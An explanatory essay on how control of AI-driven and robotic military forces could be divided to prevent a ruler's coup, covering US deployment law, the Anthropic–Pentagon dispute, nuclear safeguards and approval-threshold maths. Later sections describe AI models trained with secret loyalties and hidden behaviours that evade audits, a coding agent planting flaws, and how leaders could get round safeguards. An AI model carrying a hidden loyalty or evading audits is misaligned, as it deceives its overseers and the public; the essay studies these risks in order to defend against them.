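In June 2025 President Trump took control of about 4,000 California Guard troops over the governor's objection and sent them to Los Angeles, along with 700 marines, during protests against immigration raids. He relied on a law that lets a president call up the Guard when he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". His lawyers argued that the troops were there to protect federal agents and buildings.

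Five days after the deployment order, Judge Charles Breyer told Trump to return control of the troops to the governor, but an appeals court suspended that ruling within hours. On 2 September, after a trial, Breyer ruled that the troops had broken the Posse Comitatus Act by controlling traffic and crowds. By then only about 300 remained. A judge also ruled against a Guard deployment in Washington, D.C., and an appeals court again let the troops stay.

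Courts did better when Trump tried to send the Guard to Portland and Chicago that autumn, blocking both deployments within about a week. On 23 December the Supreme Court left the Chicago ruling in place. It thought "regular forces" probably meant the military, so the president would first have to show that he could legally use the military to enforce the law there. About a week later, Trump said he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

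The Insurrection Act would give a president the legal authority that Trump lacked in Chicago. In January 2026 he threatened to use it in Minneapolis, where people were protesting after an immigration agent shot and killed a woman. The Pentagon put about 1,500 soldiers on standby, but Trump did not invoke it during that crisis.

An American court can act within days if someone sues at once and the appeals judges agree. That is fast enough to stop a deployment planned over weeks, but not one that takes a single night. A ruling also depends on people to carry it out, as officers in Chicago did when they followed a judge's order and kept their troops off the streets.

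Congress wrote these laws with human soldiers in mind. One related provision requires the defence secretary to prevent any "member" of the army, navy, air force or marines from taking a direct part in searches, seizures and arrests, and a robot isn't a member of those services. Another lets the Pentagon lend equipment to the police. A president could lend army robots to immigration agents, whom the Posse Comitatus Act doesn't cover, and argue that no soldier had enforced any law. A judge might well reject that argument, since the act covers the use of "any part of the Army", but the law is untested on this point.

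Most of these limits work only if particular people act, or refuse to act:

| Limit | Whose cooperation it needs | If the machines obey only the president |
|---|---|---|
| Posse Comitatus Act | Prosecutors to bring charges, or officers to obey a judge | Officers may be unable to withdraw the machines |
| Conditions in the Insurrection Act | The president himself | Little changes |
| Congress's refusal to pay | Staff and suppliers who stop work | Machines keep running until they break down |
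| A governor's command of the Guard | Guard members who follow the governor | The governor may have people but no comparable machines |

### Officers and their lawyers

Officers are the only people on this list who can act between an order and its execution. American military law requires them to disobey an order that is clearly illegal, but it also presumes that orders are lawful, so anyone who refuses one risks a court martial.

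Officials can also object before they receive an order. In June 2020 Mark Esper, then defence secretary, said publicly that he opposed using the Insurrection Act against protests over the killing of George Floyd. Trump didn't use it, and dismissed Esper five months later.

That case also shows that the check is weak, because the president can replace those who object. In February 2025 Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Hegseth replaced senior military lawyers, saying he didn't want them to be roadblocks to the president's orders. Elected leaders need the power to dismiss officers to keep the army accountable, but it also lets a president remove the people most likely to tell him that an order is illegal. One section of the Senate's defence bill would at least require the Pentagon to notify Congress when certain generals and admirals leave early.

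Refusing illegal orders has become a partisan issue. In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans or former intelligence officers, posted a video reminding troops that they could refuse such orders. Trump called this seditious. The Pentagon then tried to reduce the retirement rank of one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, a former navy captain, but a judge blocked the attempt in February 2026. Republicans complained that the video named no illegal orders and encouraged soldiers to doubt their commanders. A soldier who watched the dispute would probably conclude that refusing an order is risky, even when the order is illegal.

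With an autonomous force, the president might have to replace only one commander and a few dozen operators.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, already a supplier, wanted to keep its two exceptions, for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

Negotiations failed, and on 27 February Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that the government was dropping Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon barred its other contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* recounts.

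Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the first designation in March. A court in Washington declined to suspend the second.

On 27 August Lin permanently struck down the first designation. She ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violates the right to free speech, and had given the company no proper chance to respond. She found that Anthropic had no back door into models deployed on national security systems. She also noted that, days before calling the company a risk, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to compel it to provide its technology, and that officials later kept discussing the use of its new Mythos model. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier, according to MeriTalk.

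On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The law in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the one in Washington covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to decline certain tasks counts as manipulation. They saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but wrote that the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

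Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Under the second, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but other parts of the government can still buy it.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expected the court to grant the rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

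The Pentagon has a serious argument that the president and Congress should decide what the armed forces may do because voters elected them, and that Anthropic, which nobody elected, should not add further rules. A commander also has to know that a model won't refuse a task during a battle. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are too enormous and opaque for the Pentagon to check as it would check hardware. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank has also filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI.

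Anthropic argues that today's models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets by themselves, and that surveillance law is out of date. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, for example, and AI could combine them into profiles of almost everyone. On this view, "any lawful use" would allow things that Congress never considered.

The Pentagon doesn't have to buy a product whose limits it dislikes, as Lin agreed. But whether suppliers can continue to act as a check depends more on whether it can also cut them off from other contractors. A supplier that refuses can probably survive losing one contract, but few would risk losing every customer that works for the Pentagon. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials warn that the ruling allows any administration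 to punish companies that fall out of favour. Their case is strongest when a supplier states its limits openly, as Anthropic did, because a government would have good reason to blacklist a company that hid them.

### How much can a supplier stop?

Anthropic's refusal took effect immediately, but it only slowed the Pentagon down. By June the department had moved about two-thirds of its Anthropic-based systems to competitors, including OpenAI and Google. OpenAI said its deal also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, although the contract allowed all lawful uses.

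Competition makes it harder for suppliers to block a government's use of their technology. Suppose four companies can do the job and each has an independent 70% chance of refusing a particular use. The chance that all four refuse is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so the government has a 76% chance of finding a willing supplier. With only one company, the chance would be 30%. Having a single supplier would therefore strengthen this check, but it would also give that company enormous power over the government.

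Anthropic's two exceptions also might not cover the president who kills strike organisers with drones. He approves every target himself, so his weapons are not fully autonomous, and if he follows only the 50 organisers, his surveillance isn't obviously "mass" surveillance. The killings would be illegal, and so outside "any lawful use", but his own lawyers would be the first to decide whether they were legal.

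Suppliers can also use their influence to sell more weapons. Hegseth has chosen Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, who founded the arms company Anduril, to help lead Project Meridian, a study of future warfare. The study's report, due on 28 January 2027, is meant to identify what the armed forces lack and propose solutions, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Both men run companies that could sell those solutions. Their knowledge of the technology is a good reason to consult them, but they are unlikely to recommend that the Pentagon buy fewer robots.

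### China

China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party rather than to the state. Xi Jinping chairs the party's Central Military Commission, which commands them, and he makes the final decisions. A state commission with the same name and members exists on paper. The party commission also controls the People's Armed Police, the main force for suppressing unrest.

The outside checks that have had some effect in the United States barely exist in China. The legislature does not reject military budgets, and the courts answer to the Communist Party. Chinese law requires companies to support the state's intelligence work, so an AI company could hardly refuse a military request in public and then sue the Central Military Commission.

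The remaining checks are inside the party and the army. Senior leaders could in principle unite against Xi, and officers could delay carrying out orders, as one general did in 1989. Xi has made both harder. By the end of January 2026, the party had expelled or begun investigating five of the seven people who sat on the military commission in 2022, leaving Xi and one other.

The Chinese Communist Party has never taken the army's obedience for granted. It places a political commissar beside the commander in most units, and important decisions go through party committees. This system protects the party from disloyal officers, but it also means that many people learn of an order before anyone carries it out. A robotic unit would need fewer soldiers and fewer commissars. Automation would therefore remove one of the few remaining ways Xi's own side could stop him. It would also make him more dependent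 on the engineers who control the software, whose loyalty a commissar might not be able to judge.

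## How could control of robotic forces be divided by design?

China's political commissars exist partly so that no commander can use a unit on his own. Engineers and legislators could divide control of robotic forces in a similar way, so that a ruler would still need other people after machines had replaced most of his soldiers. Most proposals for this appear in some form in Forethought's coup report. Each leaves some route to power open and would make the forces slower, more expensive or weaker in combat.

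### The nuclear precedent

In countries with nuclear weapons, a few people already control overwhelming force. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) sorts the safeguards these countries developed into three types. "Integrity of command" means weapons respond only to genuine orders. "Containment" stops one traitor or one hacked system from affecting the whole force. "Soundness of command" is a check on the order itself, such as a second person's approval or a subordinate's right to refuse an illegal order.

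Many US nuclear weapons have locks that prevent anyone from arming them without the right code. To launch a land-based missile, two officers in an underground control centre must turn their keys together, and a crew in another centre normally has to do the same.

The US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. Officers check that the order came from the president, but nobody is responsible for checking whether it is sensible. In 1973 Harold Hering, an air force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The air force removed him from the training and later discharged him.

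Torges explains this gap by the interests of commanders. They welcome protection against hackers and impostors because it secures their own control, but a check on their orders constrains them and usually needs their agreement.

Such a check may once have prevented a nuclear war. In October 1962 American ships were dropping practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59, whose exhausted captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. By the usual account, he needed the consent of Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, and Arkhipov refused. (Historians still argue about how close the captain came to firing.)

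Robots differ from nuclear weapons in ways that make the same safeguards harder to apply. Fujimoto and Benz list three differences from an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Governments developed nuclear weapons, but private companies lead in AI. Nuclear weapons need large physical plants, whereas AI is digital. And AI changes so fast that an agreement may be out of date before negotiators finish it.

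Inspectors also have much less to measure in a robot's software than they had in missiles. Under a 1987 treaty, they used a device that detected neutrons from warheads to distinguish the SS-20, a banned Soviet missile, from the SS-25, a permitted one that looked identical from the outside. No device can show in the same way whom a robot's software will obey.

Perhaps the biggest difference between nuclear weapons and robotic forces is how often people use them. A country can go decades without launching a nuclear missile, so it can put up with a cumbersome launch procedure. An army that uses robots to deliver food and watch borders can't hold a vote on every trip. Somebody has to decide which uses need special approval, and a ruler will want to keep that list short.

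### Five approvals out of seven

Suppose a country's armed robots can operate in its own cities only if five of seven officials approve. Each official has a private digital key, and the robots stay locked until their software receives five valid signatures. The official who proposes the operation counts as one of the five, so four of the other six have to agree.

Now one of them proposes something abusive, such as clearing the streets around parliament on the night before a vote. If each of the other six would wrongly agree with probability 0.2, independently of the rest, the chance that at least four do so is:

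15 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8² + 6 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8 + 0.2⁶ ≈ 0.017

The first term is the probability that exactly four people agree (there are 15 ways to choose four from six), the second that exactly five agree, and the third that all six agree. The order passes about 1.7% of the time.

Proper orders can also fail, because officials may be asleep, on a plane or cut off. If the proposer can reach each of the others with probability 0.8, and everyone he reaches agrees, the same formula with 0.2 and 0.8 swapped gives about 90%. Changing the number of approvals improves one figure at the expense of the other:

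| Approvals needed, including the proposer's | Abusive order passes | Proper order passes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.9% | 98% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 90% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 66% |
| 7 | 0.006% | 26% |

A government could name deputies to act for officials who can't be reached. If that raised the chance of reaching someone for each seat to 0.95, a proper order would pass 99.8% of the time. Without deputies, an enemy who killed three of the seven officials could stop the country from using its robots.

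The calculation assumes that the officials judge independently. If all six read the same forged intelligence report and each becomes 50% likely to agree, the abusive order passes 34% of the time.

It matters even more who chooses the officials. Suppose the leader is the proposer and has filled some of the other six seats with people who will approve anything, while the rest still wrongly agree with probability 0.2:

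| Loyalists among the other six | Abusive order passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 5.8% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 4 or more | 100% |

If robots need signatures from five of seven officials before they act, a leader who appoints all seven faces no real check. Even if each appointee decided independently and agreed with probability 0.9, the order would pass 97% of the time. The rule works only if different bodies choose the officials and the leader can't dismiss them. A senior judge, the leader of the opposition and a regional governor would be better choices than three ministers.

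This safeguard addresses a command structure that favours one person. It does not prevent a hacker or a secret loyalty from making the software ignore missing signatures. It is also too slow for an army under missile attack, so the example covers only operations at home. A ruler might try to get round that limit by declaring the strikers foreign agents and the operation national defence.

### Dividing the force itself

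Forethought also recommends that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. It is hard to say how much is enough, since 60 soldiers staged one in Dahomey in 1967. But even a fairly high limit on what one person may direct would force a plotter to find accomplices.

If each commander's key works for only 200 robots, the garrison of 20,000 has 100 commanders, and a plotter who wants 2,000 robots needs ten of them. If one commander in five would join him, about 20 are willing, but he doesn't know which ones. He would have to approach about 50 commanders to find ten, and any of the 40 who refused could report him. But if he has spent years promoting his friends, he can approach ten commanders he trusts and avoid asking the other 40.

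The cap also limits hackers, since a stolen key gives control of only 200 robots. In a war, though, a general may need 5,000 drones in one place within the hour, and having to coordinate them through 25 commanders could give the enemy an advantage. One compromise is to let five of the seven officials lift the cap for a fixed period. Whoever issues the keys could also secretly give one person 25 of them, so someone outside the army would have to track how many each person holds.

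A state can also divide the force by buying from several suppliers. Suppose each supplier's software has a 10% chance of containing a secret loyalty. With one supplier, the whole force has a 10% chance of betraying the state. With three independent suppliers, each providing a third of the robots, that chance falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least a third of the force is disloyal rises to 27%. A third may be enough for a coup if the rest of the army stays out, so more suppliers help only if the loyal robots, or people, are ready to resist.

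Three companies may also be less independent than they look. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine an attack in 2028, when a few AI coding agents write almost all American software. Foreign spies corrupt one agent, and it plants subtle flaws in the systems of banks, arms makers and government agencies for nine months before anyone notices. If three robot makers used that agent, a government that bought from all of them would still be vulnerable to a single attack.

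Using several suppliers requires several sets of spare parts, radios and training courses, so procurement officials will always have a legitimate reason to choose just one. Competition also weakens suppliers' power to refuse an abusive request, so a country may have to decide whether it is more worried about disloyalty from a company or from its president.

### What audits for secret loyalties have found

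Auditors try to find out whether an AI system serves someone it shouldn't. The 2025 Anthropic experiment described earlier, by Samuel Marks and colleagues, suggested that auditors could find a hidden objective if they had access to the model's internals and training data. Later experiments on many more models have had less encouraging results.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. They also trained the models not to disclose these behaviours. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best additional tool, which had a second AI write many varied prompts, raised that to 58%. Tools that examine a model's internals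 did worse than the best questioning tools, which is surprising given the earlier result.

If audits failed independently, three with a 58% success rate would catch 93% of cases. But success varied greatly from model to model, so if one audit fails on a model, the next probably will too. The investigator also knew there was something to find, which a real auditor doesn't.

Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested political loyalty more directly in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained models of three sizes to promote one politician's interests in harmful ways while otherwise behaving normally. Auditors who could only interact with the models could not reliably detect the loyalty unless they knew which politician it served. Even when they knew, their best questioning method succeeded in at most 17% of attempts. Checking the training data worked much better, because an AI monitor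 could pick out suspicious samples.

These models are smaller than the leading ones, and researchers built them for study, so the percentages may not carry over to a military system. Still, the experiments give governments good reason to demand access to training data as well as the finished model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* offers another reason for hope: a secret loyalty always has a beneficiary. Auditors could list the people who might want one, starting with the head of the company and the head of state, and test the model for loyalty to each.

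The same paper mentions a leading, publicly available model that looked up one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This appears to be Grok 4. In July 2025, users found it searching for Elon Musk's opinions. Its maker, xAI, said the model did this to match the company's views, and changed its instructions. If that is right, users in effect got answers adjusted to suit the owner, even though nobody had deliberately made the model loyal to him.

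Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that every American body now able to evaluate the leading models belongs to the executive branch. Those bodies have good reason to look for loyalty to a company or to China, but little reason to look for loyalty to the president. The article recommends that Congress give the job of auditing models to its own Government Accountability Office or to a new body that the president doesn't control. AI companies might welcome this, because a company under pressure to insert a loyalty could truthfully reply that the auditors would find it.

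Deep audits create security risks. Auditors need access to the model and its training data, which foreign spies would want to steal, and anyone with enough access to inspect a model may also have enough to alter it.

### Records that nobody can quietly change

Banerjee and Aarne also call for tamper-proof logs. One way to make them is to give each entry a fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the entry's contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone later alters an entry, its fingerprint changes, and so does every one after it. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest fingerprint can then detect the change. A court, a parliamentary committee and an opposition party could each keep the fingerprint without seeing the entries, so the army's movements would stay secret.

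Engineers can fingerprint a whole AI model too. Forethought suggests doing so immediately after training and storing the fingerprint in several safe places. Before a robot leaves its base, a technician can use the fingerprint to check that its software is the version the auditors examined. This check would reveal later tampering but miss a loyalty that someone put in during training.

Logs can't stop a coup that takes one night, but they are more useful against slow abuses, such as police robots that repeatedly appear at one party's meetings.

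### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose building a check into the machines. They want AI agents, at least in government and other high-stakes work, to be loyal only within the law. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen".

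Earlier writers assumed that programmers would have to translate a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is no longer necessary, because current models can read statutes and reason about them fairly well.

Their main argument is that the risk of prison, a lawsuit and disgrace deters human officials from breaking the law, but a machine risks none of these. They give the example of a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note telling the pharmacist to withhold the man's medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. In the United States the prisoner could sue the warden. If an AI warden did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the relevant law applies only to a "person". At a workshop on the idea, few participants disputed that the threat of liability would restrain government AI less than it restrains human officials,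 according to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

One difficulty is that people disagree about what the law requires. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the machine predict how a court would rule. The machine would have to ignore the chance of bribing the judge or getting a presidential pardon, since neither makes an act legal. But many questions about presidential power never reach a court. The president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and a robot that accepted them all would be no check on him. If robots followed the courts instead, a single judge might change the behaviour of every machine in the country at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to panels of judges drawn at random from around the country.

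The laws of war are especially hard to apply mechanically because attackers have to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and there is no formula for doing so.

A ruler can also deceive the machine about the facts. The forged doctor's note that fooled a human pharmacist could equally have fooled a law-abiding robot. The president who wants to kill strike organisers could tell his drones that the organisers are terrorists on their way to blow up a railway station, and supply false intercepts as evidence. He could deceive soldiers this way too, but some of them might have a cousin in the union who knows the story is false.

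Commanders raise a different objection, that they need forces that obey. A weapon that wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target can get the soldiers relying on it killed, as Lawfare's report acknowledges. The Pentagon made a related argument in court against Anthropic in March 2026, that the company might disable or alter its model during a war if it thought the armed forces had crossed one of its red lines, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Anthropic answered that it has no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed its models, and that the Pentagon can test them first, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). An army can plan around refusals it discovers in testing much more easily than around a supplier who might intervene from a distance, though it can't test every situation that a war will produce.

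A machine able to refuse a tyrant might also refuse a legitimate government. For example, a robot trained to treat any use of the army against an elected governor as suspect might have refused Eisenhower's order to protect the students in Little Rock. Because robots with the same software make the same mistake, a wrong refusal could disable the whole force when an elected government most needs it.

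A short list of forbidden acts would reduce this risk. Robots might refuse only orders to keep legislators out of parliament, detain judges or fire on unarmed crowds, acts that legitimate governments almost never need. They would obey all other orders, including many bad ones, so the list would do little against a leader who removes checks on his power one lawful step at a time.

Engineers may also be unable to make such a refusal reliable. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) questions the proposal's technical feasibility as well as its legal foundations. A robot that obeys the law in every test might still break it in a real crisis, so this safeguard also depends on audits.

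### A reserve of people

If robots refuse an order or obey the wrong person, a government needs another force. It could keep a reserve of soldiers and police whose vehicles, radios and weapons work without the robots' software. The reserve would help if hacking, secret loyalties or a mistaken mass refusal made all the robots unavailable at once.

The reserve would cost $300 million a year if each of its 5,000 people cost $60,000. Running all 20,000 robots continuously for a year would cost about $175 million at the future price of $1 an hour mentioned earlier.

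A reserve of 5,000 people would probably lose a battle against 20,000 armed robots, but it might not have to fight one. Robots run out of charge and ammunition, so the reserve could guard the charging stations and armouries under a separate chain of command. Anyone plotting a coup would then have to win over the guards or finish before the robots' batteries ran down. The reserve might stage a coup of its own, as human forces often have, but that would be harder with the robots opposing it.

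### Who could remove the safeguards?

A ruler who can't get past a safeguard may try to abolish it. Some would be much easier to abolish than others:

| Safeguard | Who could remove or weaken it |
|---|---|
| Approval by five of seven officials | A leader who gains control of the appointments |
| Limits on each commander's robots | Whoever issues the keys |
| Several suppliers | Procurement officials who prefer one system, or a company that buys its rivals |
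| Outside audits | Companies that deny access, or whoever appoints the auditors |
| Tamper-resistant logs | Whoever runs the robots, though people with copies of the fingerprints would notice |
| Refusal of unlawful orders | Whoever controls software updates |
| Human-crewed reserve | Anyone looking for budget cuts |

Software updates are the weakest point because one update could remove several of these protections at once. A government could require the same five signatures for an update as for a deployment. Urgent security fixes would then take longer, and hackers might exploit the delay.

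These measures would do little to stop a company head who secretly built his own army, because he wouldn't install them in his robots. To address that danger, Forethought proposes government oversight of AI-driven weapons development and AI systems that refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. That refusal needs to be stated as a separate rule because inserting a secret loyalty may not be illegal.

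Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many safeguards on the way to power, but thinks they would still prevent most attempts. Many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would do it if they commanded an obedient army but wouldn't spend years dismantling protections first. That seems plausible for a general or a company executive, but less so for elected leaders, some of whom have spent years weakening courts and electoral commissions.

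Politicians are most likely to agree to such rules while they don't know who will command the machines. A party that might lose the next election has a selfish reason to limit what the winner can do with a robotic army. Once the robots are in service, a party that expects to keep control of them will have much less reason to accept a limit.
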